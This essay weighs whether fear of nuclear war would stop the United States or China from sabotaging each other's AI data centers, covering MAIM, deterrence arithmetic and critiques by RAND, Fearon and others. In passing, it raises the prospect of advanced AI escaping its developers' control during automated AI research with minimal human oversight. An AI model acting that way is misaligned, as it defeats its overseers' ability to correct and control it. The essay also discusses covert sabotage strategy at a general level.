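# Would Sabotage of American or Chinese AI Data Centers Lead to Major War?

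## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, large buildings filled with specialized chips. The United States and China lead the field, and both have nuclear weapons. If one of them seemed about to build an AI system powerful enough to give it lasting dominance, would the other attack its data centers or hold back for fear of war?

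Strategists who ask whether sabotaging AI data centers would lead to major war usually have one of two hypothetical technologies in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The argument only requires a government to believe that its rival is close to either one and that arriving second would be intolerable, even if the government is wrong about how close the technology is.

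Either the United States or China could be the attacker. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) covers one case in which Washington threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers because Beijing is on the cusp of superintelligence, and another in which Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin makes the same threat against an American project. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, its analyst Jacob Stokes recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Armed forces have already attacked data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, according to Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026), though these attacks came during existing wars.

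### The argument in premises

Some advocates of an American lead in AI think the fear of war settles the matter. An American project need not slow down on account of foreign sabotage, in their view, because no foreign government would dare. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A nuclear power would treat a serious attack on its data centers as an act of war.
2. War between nuclear powers could be catastrophic.
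3. Leaders know this.
4. So no one will attack.

"Major war" here means large-scale fighting between nuclear powers, whether or not anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and premise 3 is nearly as hard. The problem is in the step to the conclusion, because premise 1 concerns a *serious* attack and line 4 omits the word "serious".

"No one will attack" can mean that nobody will openly bomb a nuclear power's data centers, or that nobody will sabotage them in any way. The premises support the claim about bombing well, but they give the broader claim very little support unless an advocate adds that any sabotage worth attempting would do enough harm to count as an act of war, and that the victim would know whom to blame. Neither addition is obviously true. Stokes, who wants Washington to study even the bombing option and its risk of general war, is less worried about the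 risk from hacking. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his judgment that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

Even the claim about bombing depends on the usually unstated premise that leaders fear war more than what the rival's AI would do to them. The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think this may be true of China, whose leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that it is true of every country. In their view, a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

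Suppose a leader weighs only the benefit of stopping the rival, *B*, against the harm of a war, *C*. If an attack has probability *s* of stopping the rival and probability *w* of starting a war, the leader attacks only if *sB* is greater than *wC*, or equivalently if *w* is less than *sB*/*C*. If the leader thinks war would be a hundred times worse than losing the AI race, and the attack is certain to work, the leader will accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the limit falls to half a percent.

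Real leaders do not reason this precisely, and nobody knows the values, but the inequality shows why a very large *C* does not settle whether sabotage would be deterred. A nuclear war would do about the same damage however it began, but a missile is far more likely to start one than a stolen password. An advocate of the broader claim can fairly reply that when *C* is enormous, even a small *w* may be enough to deter. That reply is weaker if leaders come to see a rival's superintelligence as the end of their own state, because *B* is then nearly as large as *C*, and a desperate government might run risks that would otherwise look insane.

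### From spying to missiles

An attacker could target any part of AI infrastructure, which includes the data centers, chips, power supply and networks that developers use to train and run advanced models. The means range from spying to kinetic attack, which uses physical force, such as a missile, drone or bomb. Two other means fall between these: covert sabotage, which is deliberate damage or disruption by an attacker who intends to stay unidentified, and cyberattack by a state that makes no effort to hide.

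| Type of attack | How visible | How damaging | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying and theft | Often unnoticed, sometimes for good | Breaks nothing, but can cost the victim its lead | The victim cannot take a secret back |
| Covert sabotage | The effects may pass for a malfunction; the author hides | From a spoiled training run to months of lost operation | Quick for software, slow for ruined equipment |
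| Open cyberattack | Plain to the victim and usually to the public | Wide disruption, rarely physical | Mostly, once engineers rebuild the systems |
| Kinetic attack | Plain to the whole world at once | Destroys buildings and chips, and may kill people | Slow and expensive; deaths are permanent |

Attackers have already tried some of the quieter methods. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that security researchers learned of. In one, an intruder stole intellectual property from an AI data center belonging to a top American technology company. In the other, someone tried and failed to disable a single component at a similar site, which would have knocked the whole facility offline for months. Theft breaks nothing, but it belongs on the list because a state that can copy its rival's models has less reason to destroy them. Wildeford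 and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind.

The damage from open cyberattack is the hardest to judge. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* says that cyber conflict has done its targets considerable harm but has never disabled an adversary's society in the way people once feared, even in the war in Ukraine. It also treats hacking as the field where AGI would most plausibly outdo humans, so past attacks may be a poor guide to one that advanced AI helps to carry out.

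Data centers are easy targets for the more violent forms of sabotage. Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that they are big and immobile, and take a great deal of money and labor to replace. How long the damage lasts depends partly on whether the country attacked can still get chips. Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed processors in the centers that Ukraine struck. A country with better suppliers could rebuild sooner, or move its training to another site.

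Making sabotage less likely to provoke a war also tends to make it less useful to the attacker. Malware that technicians can clear in a week gives the victim little reason to fight, but it delays the victim by only a week. Sabotage that passes for a malfunction escapes retaliation, but it can't serve as a warning. Much of the disagreement is over whether an attack can do damage that lasts long enough to matter while keeping the attacker hidden well enough to avoid retaliation.

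### Thresholds and escalation

The armed-response threshold is the level of harm at which the victim would respond with military force. The nuclear threshold is the higher level at which the victim would use nuclear weapons. A sub-threshold attack is one that the attacker intends to keep below the armed-response threshold. An attack can cross the armed-response threshold and still be far below the nuclear threshold, since the victim can respond with conventional forces. The fear behind premise 2 is that fighting between nuclear powers might escalate to the use of nuclear weapons.

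The victim decides where these levels lie, sometimes only after the attack, and governments may keep them vague on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival appears to want to find out how destructive the attack would have to be.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether anyone intends it or not. It is deliberate when a government chooses to intensify or widen the conflict, for instance by answering sabotage with an air strike. It is inadvertent when a government takes a step it considers limited but the other side thinks crosses a line. Data centers carry a particular risk of inadvertent escalation because, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, some run both AI systems and everyday cloud services.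 An attacker who only wants to halt a training run may also cut off payments and email across a country, which the victim could easily mistake for the start of a general assault. Premise 3 does not rule this out, because a leader who plans a small attack out of fear of war can still start one.

### Deterrence and the attacker's motive

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening harm in return, which raises *w* or *C* in the notation above. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making success unlikely, which lowers *s*. The argument from fear of war relies entirely on punishment. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American strategy, which they call risky, that would use both. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden AI projects against attack, and make it difficult for an enemy to tell where to strike.

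A threat of punishment also depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and convincing others of it. A government may identify the attacker but fail to persuade its allies, or it may prefer to keep quiet. Unlike a threat of war, hardened defenses work just as well against an unknown attacker.

Location matters too, because American companies also build data centers abroad. A nuclear umbrella, also called extended deterrence, is a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An attacker might reasonably wonder whether an American president would risk American cities over a data center in another country.

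A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. A government has more reason to heed a threat of war when it is considering a preventive attack. If it expects missiles within the hour, it has little to lose by firing first, but if it is worried about next year's AI model, it can wait, negotiate or try something milder.

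By these definitions, an attack on a data center to stop a superintelligence would normally be preventive. Writers on the subject use the terms loosely. TIME's essay uses the phrase "preemptive sabotage," and Hendrycks and Khoja write of "AI preemption," which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They have a reason, since they expect states to regard a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But "preventive" is still the better word, because at the moment of the attack the system would be unfinished and the attacker could only guess at its owner's plans for it.

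### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the recent debate responds to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, which discourages states from trying. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage could include cyberattacks on foreign data centers and even kinetic strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. The analogy is loose, because a state practicing MAIM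 acts before its rival's AI is finished instead of retaliating after an attack.

Under MAIM, the saboteur threatens the AI project, and the project's owner threatens the saboteur with war. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that the threat of war may cancel the threat of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect a dangerous standoff. They rate the risk of war as high if countries hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage, and just as high if the United States races for control of the technology. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that the risk of escalation rises under both deterrence and a race. If that is right, ruling out MAIM would not by itself make war less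 likely.

### The points in dispute

Most of the open questions concern *w*, the chance that an attack starts a war. How minor an attack do nuclear threats cover, and do they cover one on a data center on an ally's soil? Could covert sabotage like Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, set back a nuclear power without provoking it? Would the victim identify the attacker and be willing to name it? How often have states responded with force to past cyber or physical attacks?

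Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Wildeford and Delaney about *B*, the value of stopping the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think the only state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Wildeford and Delaney think rivals could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In that case, the loser of an AI race would still have its deterrent and would have much less reason to risk an attack.

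## The case that fear of major war will prevent an attack

A government might leave a rival's data centers alone because it fears war, or because it thinks it could tolerate losing the AI race. Advocates of an American lead mostly cite the fear of war. The scholars who best support their conclusion that a rival would not attack rely at least as much on the idea that losing would be tolerable, and some of those scholars would prefer that nobody raced.

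### What advocates of an American lead expect

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made what is probably the best-known case for an American lead. He does not think fear of war will prevent an attack. He expects the arrival of superintelligence to be one of the most unstable moments in international history, and writes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous." A country that builds superintelligence will need time to turn it into weapons, factories and robots. Until then, a rival can still eliminate the country's advantage by destroying its data centers, and will know that it must act soon or lose the chance.

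In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the United States would find its data centers so hard to defend that it would end up "protecting data centers with the threat of nuclear retaliation," which might hold the rival back. He compared this to West Berlin around 1960, when Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear war if it encroached on the city. But he called the nuclear threat "a terrible option" and thought it "kind of insane" that things had gone well in Berlin.

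The Berlin precedent supports the narrow claim that fear of major war deters open attack. Soviet forces surrounded West Berlin and never tried to seize it. But American threats did not prevent pressure short of an assault. In 1961 East Germany built a wall around the city, and the Western powers did not go to war over it.

Aschenbrenner would prefer a lead of perhaps two years, long enough for China to see that it cannot win. The United States would then offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts on their part to sabotage Western efforts." He would not need the offer for this purpose if he thought nuclear weapons already ruled out such attempts.

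Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), also want the United States to reach superintelligence first, and they are even less confident that rivals will not interfere. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and intelligence officers, and concluded that adversaries will "almost certainly aim to knock out" the American data centers behind a superintelligence project. They also describe a scenario that national security professionals consider a real possibility, in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, deniably sabotages the lab, and finishes the work at home.

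The Harrises propose making data centers secure enough that any serious attack would leave evidence of who did it, which would then produce "a credible threat of retaliation." On this view, the United States still has to build deterrence by punishment. They also want an American project to work alongside offensive operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries. Fear of war evidently does not stop them from recommending sabotage, even though the main rival of the United States also has nuclear weapons.

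Both works support the claim that a rival will probably not attack openly if the United States makes its threats believable and can identify the attacker. Neither supports the broader conclusion that no one will attack, and the narrower claim has little bearing on sabotage that the attacker can plausibly deny.

The more decisive superintelligence looks, the stronger the case for racing toward it, but also the stronger the rival's case for attacking. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner suggested that superintelligence might find a way to deactivate an enemy's nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed that, they would have an enormous incentive to stop an American project, and a threat of nuclear war would frighten them less, because they would expect to lose their own deterrent anyway. Anyone who argues for racing and expects the rival to show restraint needs some reason to think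 that coming second would be tolerable.

### Whether a nuclear power could live with coming second

The political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. He concludes that fear that a rival will develop AGI first justifies neither intensive arms racing nor a preemptive attack. His argument appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by RAND, an American policy research organization.

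His argument starts from what strategists call the nuclear revolution. Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear power can destroy the cities without defeating the army first. This is why North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, no longer needs a powerful ally to deter an invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make the Kim government give up its own.

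AGI could overturn this only if it let its owner destroy an enemy's arsenal in a single strike or stop nearly every weapon the enemy launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AGI would have no data for estimating the chance of success. Hacking the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only for a while. Missile defense is harder still, because the enemy can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its bombs some other way.

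A president might still fear retaliation even if an AI system correctly located all of China's nuclear weapons. On a podcast from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located them all with complete certainty. A president who doubted that claim would still have to plan for retaliation.

AGI might also give its owner spectacular economic growth, but Fearon points out that growth does not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed enemy. It would not allow much blackmail either, because the weaker side could answer any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Stokes's report for CNAS makes a similar but weaker argument that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would have to apply it to particular tasks and would sometimes fail.

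All of this reduces *B*, the value to a leader of stopping the rival. If China came second, it might lose influence, markets and perhaps some disputed territory, but it would not lose its independence. That gives its leaders a reason to fear war more than a rival's AI, and the four-premise argument depends on their doing so.

The strength of this reason depends on limits to what AGI can do, and Fearon admits that he cannot prove where those limits lie. He fairly objects to arguments that assume AGI can do anything physics allows. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would break deterrence. Aschenbrenner describes a similar scenario, in which a superintelligence manipulates the opposing generals. Fearon considers powers on this scale fanciful, but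 no experiment has settled whether AGI could have them, and a frightened government would not be able to settle it either.

Fearon also concedes a possibility that is more troubling in practice. AGI might weaken nuclear forces as countries deploy them today, even if those countries could later restore them with new submarines, decoys or tighter security. He doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike in the meantime, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. The volume's editors add that a leader's beliefs can matter more than the facts, since a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

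Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time, could change the calculation about nuclear deterrence. A country with ten years to adapt its forces can be relaxed about a rival's progress, but a country with three months may not be able to adapt at all.

Fearon's own account of how nuclear powers fight raises another difficulty. He compares prewar great-power conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's fellow guest on 80,000 Hours, calls this a contest of nerves. It is not obvious who would win such a contest over a data center. If China bombed an American cluster, Washington would have to decide how much nuclear risk to run over a building that had already been destroyed, while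 Beijing would believe it was fighting off its own subjugation. For fear of war to prevent the attack, Washington would have to care more than Beijing, or Beijing would at least have to think so.

Fearon's reasoning slightly weakens the threat of punishment. If China could survive losing the AI race, the United States could survive losing a data center, and a nuclear response would look wildly disproportionate. But the United States could still respond with conventional weapons, and the risk of escalation from there would be frightening enough to deter an attack.

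### The difficulty of planning a strike

A government willing to run the risk would still have to decide what to hit and when. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that neither the United States nor China has a good answer. They argued that neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr's 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objections to MAIM, the proposed condition in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

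The RAND objection is strong against a campaign to destroy a country's AI industry, but weaker against an attempt to stop one project. Aschenbrenner pictures an attack on the particular cluster where superintelligence is running, and Patel observed in their interview that a cruise missile could wreck even a giant data center. The hundreds of other targets matter if the owner can shift the work to them after losing the main site. In that case, a single strike would start a war and delay the project by only a few months. The objection is much weaker if the owner has put nearly everything in one place.

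Deciding when to strike may be harder than choosing a target. The RAND researchers saw no obvious threshold at which a government should strike, and doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar view by listing the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work in the Cold War. Each side knew what counted as an attack, could see one coming and would know who had launched it. Each expected its own forces to survive and hit back effectively. The weapons stayed inert until someone used them, and both governments understood the arrangement.

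AI offers much less of this, in their view. Progress comes in small steps, none big enough to justify a war. A government could hide a project, or work in the open while outsiders misjudged what its systems could do. Sabotage might fail, and the owner might rebuild or move. An advanced AI system might escape its makers' control, which a warhead cannot do. Hardly any government yet thinks in terms of MAIM. The world treats training an AI model as ordinary business and missile strikes on data centers as an outrage, so whoever struck first would look like the aggressor.

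Wildeford and Delaney infer that a government might not carry out a threat to attack, especially since a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Of the factors they list, unclear red lines and hidden projects support the fear-of-war argument because they make a would-be attacker hesitate. Difficult attribution weakens it, since a victim who cannot identify the saboteur has nobody to punish.

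The RAND researchers also argued that threats of sabotage would not slow anyone down, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the strike. That possibility could also persuade an anxious rival to strike early, while a strike could still work. But striking early means acting on weaker evidence, and a cautious leader would find it hard to justify a war over a system that might never become very capable.

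Their most serious objection was that mutual threats would make each government watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia," which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat to sabotage a bid for dominance is self-defense. Whoever is right about that, the hair-trigger objection is a reason for governments not to adopt MAIM, but it is poor evidence that nobody will attack, because it depends on the possibility that one of them might attack by mistake.

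In his 2026 essay, Mazarr also questions whether a rival would ever face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to be strong in some fields but weak in others. Biology, scientific discovery and strategy involve so many interacting causes that more intelligence may not produce proportionate gains. Scientists would still have to test new discoveries, and manufacturers would still have to make new products, which could take years.

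Mazarr also gives some evidence of what the two governments think. American officials and AI leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. He says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe experts who see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This is some of the most useful evidence for this case because it concerns the beliefs of the people who would order an attack. But it could become outdated, as Mazarr accepts that everything could change if one side saw a single, profound threshold ahead. He notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

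Gradual change can also be dangerous. A government that sees itself falling a little further behind every year may decide it is better to fight now than later. Mazarr's argument is strongest if the government that is behind expects to catch up, or at least to remain secure.

Mazarr proposes replacing mutual threats with a "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr does not expect promises alone to do much, because the two governments trust each other so little. The United States would also invest heavily in intelligence about foreign AI programs, and keep up its own research so that it never fell far enough behind to panic. Most importantly, it would make its AI infrastructure and its society harder to cripple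 by dispersing, hiding, hardening and duplicating critical systems.

Mazarr thinks that MAIM, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it, reverses the logic of the Cold War. According to him, the nuclear standoff was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other had forces that would survive and retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides would keep the ability to strike first and be ready to use it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the same lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and propose to deter AI-fueled conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

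The people who have thought hardest about why an attack would be foolish do not want to rely on fear of nuclear war alone to protect American data centers. They also want the data centers to be resilient enough that an attack would fail, a strategy known as deterrence by denial.

### What odds would justify an attack

The inequality introduced earlier, in which a leader attacks only if *sB* is greater than *wC*, combines these arguments. The chance of war, *w*, should strictly include only the risk that the attack adds. A leader who already expects war adds less risk by attacking, which is one reason crises are so dangerous.

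Suppose, for illustration, that a major war would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, that stopping the rival would bring 100 units of benefit, and that the attack has a 30 percent chance of working. The attack is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than 3 percentage points, because 0.3 × 100 ÷ 1,000 is 0.03. If stopping the rival is worth 500 units, the limit rises to 15 percentage points. Fearon's view of AGI suggests the lower value, and Aschenbrenner's suggests the higher one.

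Now suppose the leader thinks a bombing raid would add 20 percentage points to the chance of war, and covert sabotage would add only 0.2. Covert sabotage is also less likely to work, so the table shows two possible chances of success for it.

| Attack | Chance of success (*s*) | Added chance of war (*w*) | Highest acceptable *w* if *B* = 100 | Highest acceptable *w* if *B* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
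| Bombing | 30% | 20% | 3% | 15% |
| Covert sabotage, fairly effective | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Covert sabotage, feeble | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Bombing is not worth the risk in either column, even for a leader who badly wants to stop the rival. The fairly effective sabotage is worth the risk in both, although it fails nineteen times out of twenty. The feeble sabotage is worth the risk only for the leader who puts a high value on stopping the rival.

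Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the ratio of *s*, the chance that it succeeds, to *w*, the chance that it starts a war. If a war would be ten times as bad as stopping the rival would be good, the attack has to be more than ten times as likely to succeed as to start a war. If a war would be only twice as bad, the ratio has to be more than two. Bombing does badly on this test because what makes it effective also makes it an unmistakable act of war. A covert operation can pass even if it is unlikely to succeed, as long as it is much less likely to start a war.

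The calculation leaves out some reasons not to attack that a sensible leader would weigh. An attacker whose cover failed might face sanctions or retaliatory sabotage, even without a war. Most attacks would only delay a rival, which makes them worth less than the full *B*. Some leaders might also refuse to accept any increase in the risk of nuclear war, but a government that followed that rule would have to give up much of its spying too.

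An advocate of the broad claim has one good reply left, which is that *s* and *w* may rise together. Sabotage that sets a rival back a year might anger it about as much as a bombing would, and the rival would try as hard as it could to find out who was responsible. If every operation large enough to matter carried a risk of war close to that of bombing, fear of war would deter covert sabotage too. Fearon, Mazarr, and Wildeford and Delaney do not show this. Their arguments give a state strong reason not to strike openly, but much less reason to refrain from patient, covert sabotage.

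## The case that sabotage short of war remains likely

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not deny that nuclear powers are afraid of fighting each other, but they think sabotage is likely anyway. They argue that a government that expects to become permanently subordinate will try to prevent it, and can begin with deniable steps that few victims would go to war over. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a description of current relations between the AI powers and as an arrangement they should deliberately strengthen. Predicting attacks depends on the description, which could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

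### Why a state that is falling behind would act

Hendrycks and Khoja trace the motive for sabotage to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country can gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could be decisive. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as human ones, a six-month head start would amount to five years of progress at human speed.

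Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. People who run AI companies have an interest in making these claims, so they are weak evidence that using AI to speed up AI research would work. But foreign intelligence services will likely read them, and a cautious government can't stake its survival on Altman and Amodei being wrong.

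American promises would not reassure China much. According to Delaney, if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could defeat any rival, the pressures that normally hold governments to their word would no longer apply. Washington could try to bind itself by building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks its replacement by any AI without the same rule, but Delaney suspects Washington would be reluctant to go that far. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint, because China would have to give up sabotage while sabotage still worked, in exchange for a promise it could not enforce later.

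Even if the United States could defeat China, it might decide not to try. Delaney notes that a confrontation could reduce its trade, draw resources away from its rapid growth, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese warheads survived. Chinese leaders might therefore keep control of their country after losing the AI race, but only as long as Washington judged that a confrontation wasn't worth these losses and risks.

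A country could have a motive to sabotage a rival's AI project even if the rival had no hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect minimal human oversight during a recursion, when AI systems would be designing their successors, and they think the developer might lose control of the result. An AI system that escaped American control could be as dangerous to China as one that obeyed American orders. It could be just as dangerous to Britain or Japan, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect even American allies to be alarmed.

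Wildeford, Delaney and the researcher David Abecassis question whether governments have the foresight to act on any of this. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little foresight, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even in quiet times. That is a good reason to expect intrusions but a weaker reason to expect damage, because a unit that has secretly gained access to a rival's systems normally needs permission from superiors to break anything, and they have to consider the risk of war.

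The targets are also vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to bury easily, and most labs have lax security. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on its models.

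### Keeping sabotage from growing into war

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several ways to limit escalation. Governments would declare a ladder of responses in advance, so that a rival knew which activities would provoke which kinds of interference and could stop before the interference became more severe. They would put data centers far from cities, so that even a physical attack would kill fewer people. They would also let each other see enough of their AI work to avoid attacking because of a wrong guess about it.

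Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers and checks on the location of chips as ways to provide that transparency. They expect the threat of sabotage, rather than goodwill, to motivate governments to accept such measures, and later to help enforce whatever the governments agree. The arrangement would only have to hold for some years, until governments could replace it with something easier to verify.

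A declared escalation ladder is hard to combine with deniable sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild interventions to show a rival that the saboteur is unhappy and prepared to go further. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage damages a project no matter who did it. Both points are sound, but they apply to different operations. Sabotage can delay a project even if it passes for a fault, but it works as a warning only if the victim is fairly sure who did it, and the victim then also knows whom to punish.

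The proposals also conflict with the advice from RAND. Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, wants the United States to make its AI infrastructure hard to cripple. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid any hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney puts the reasoning most bluntly, arguing that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want data centers to have the very best cybersecurity. Weaker security lets rivals see what is going on and keeps cyberattacks effective, so they have less reason to use missiles.

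The illustrative numbers in the previous section help show when this would be true. Bombing had a 30 percent chance of working and added 20 percentage points to the chance of war. The fairly effective covert sabotage had a 5 percent chance of working and added 0.2 points. A war did the attacker 1,000 units of harm. The expected gain from each attack is *sB* − *wC*.

| Value of stopping the rival (*B*) | Expected gain from covert sabotage | Expected gain from bombing | What the leader does | What the leader does if defenses rule out covert sabotage |
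|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23 | −50 | Sabotages covertly | Nothing |
| 700 | 33 | 10 | Sabotages covertly | Bombs |
| 900 | 43 | 70 | Bombs | Bombs |

Better cybersecurity protects the United States from the leader in the top row and makes no difference against the leader in the bottom row. It makes things worse only in the middle row, where *B* is between about 670 and 790. The exact range is not meaningful because the inputs are invented. But Delaney's advice makes sense only if the rival is desperate enough to bomb but not so desperate as to prefer bombing, and that may be a narrow set of circumstances. Hardening that also protected the buildings from bombs would narrow it further.

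### Whether sabotage is aggression, and whether it is too risky

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja instead apply that description to the pursuit of total dominance, and say that a state that interferes with it is defending a balance of power. They also suggest that a state could reasonably treat a rival's bid for superintelligence as an act of war.

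This defense works only if the project is a bid for dominance. A company that trains a large model to sell to banks and hospitals uses much the same buildings and chips as one that hopes to build a weapon, and the saboteur would have to tell the two apart from outside. Winning the moral argument would also do little to prevent a war, because the victim decides how to respond, and an American president whose country had just lost a data center would be very unlikely to accept that the attacker was acting in self-defense.

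Hendrycks and Khoja admit that most of the world does not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect that to change once security officials grasp the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison shows that ideas about war can change a great deal, but not that they will change in time, since in the nuclear case they changed after the United States had destroyed two cities. Covert sabotage, however, requires a much smaller shift in attitudes than bombing does. Delaney says that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, while states already treat cyberattacks as normal.

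Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who call MAIM too risky are blaming it for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence about a rival's progress, or a sudden jump in what AI can do, could push a frightened government into attacking too early whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM as a policy. They would rather have governments discuss thresholds and responses than guess at each other's. *Against racing to AGI* gives them some support, arguing that racing raises the risk of nuclear conflict and that international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, would be much less risky. But its support for deterrence is tentative, and showing that a race is dangerous does not by itself answer RAND's objection that open threats would put governments on a hair trigger.

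Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a huge number of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. Abecassis objects that this process might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise, since laws with vague words like "reasonable" still influence what people do. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

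Vague red lines can discourage a careful government, but a determined one can exploit them. Delaney describes how the United States might add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that China never saw a step big enough to justify an attack. This favors covert sabotage over bombing, because a government can carry out a hidden operation without the dramatic public reason it would need for a missile strike.

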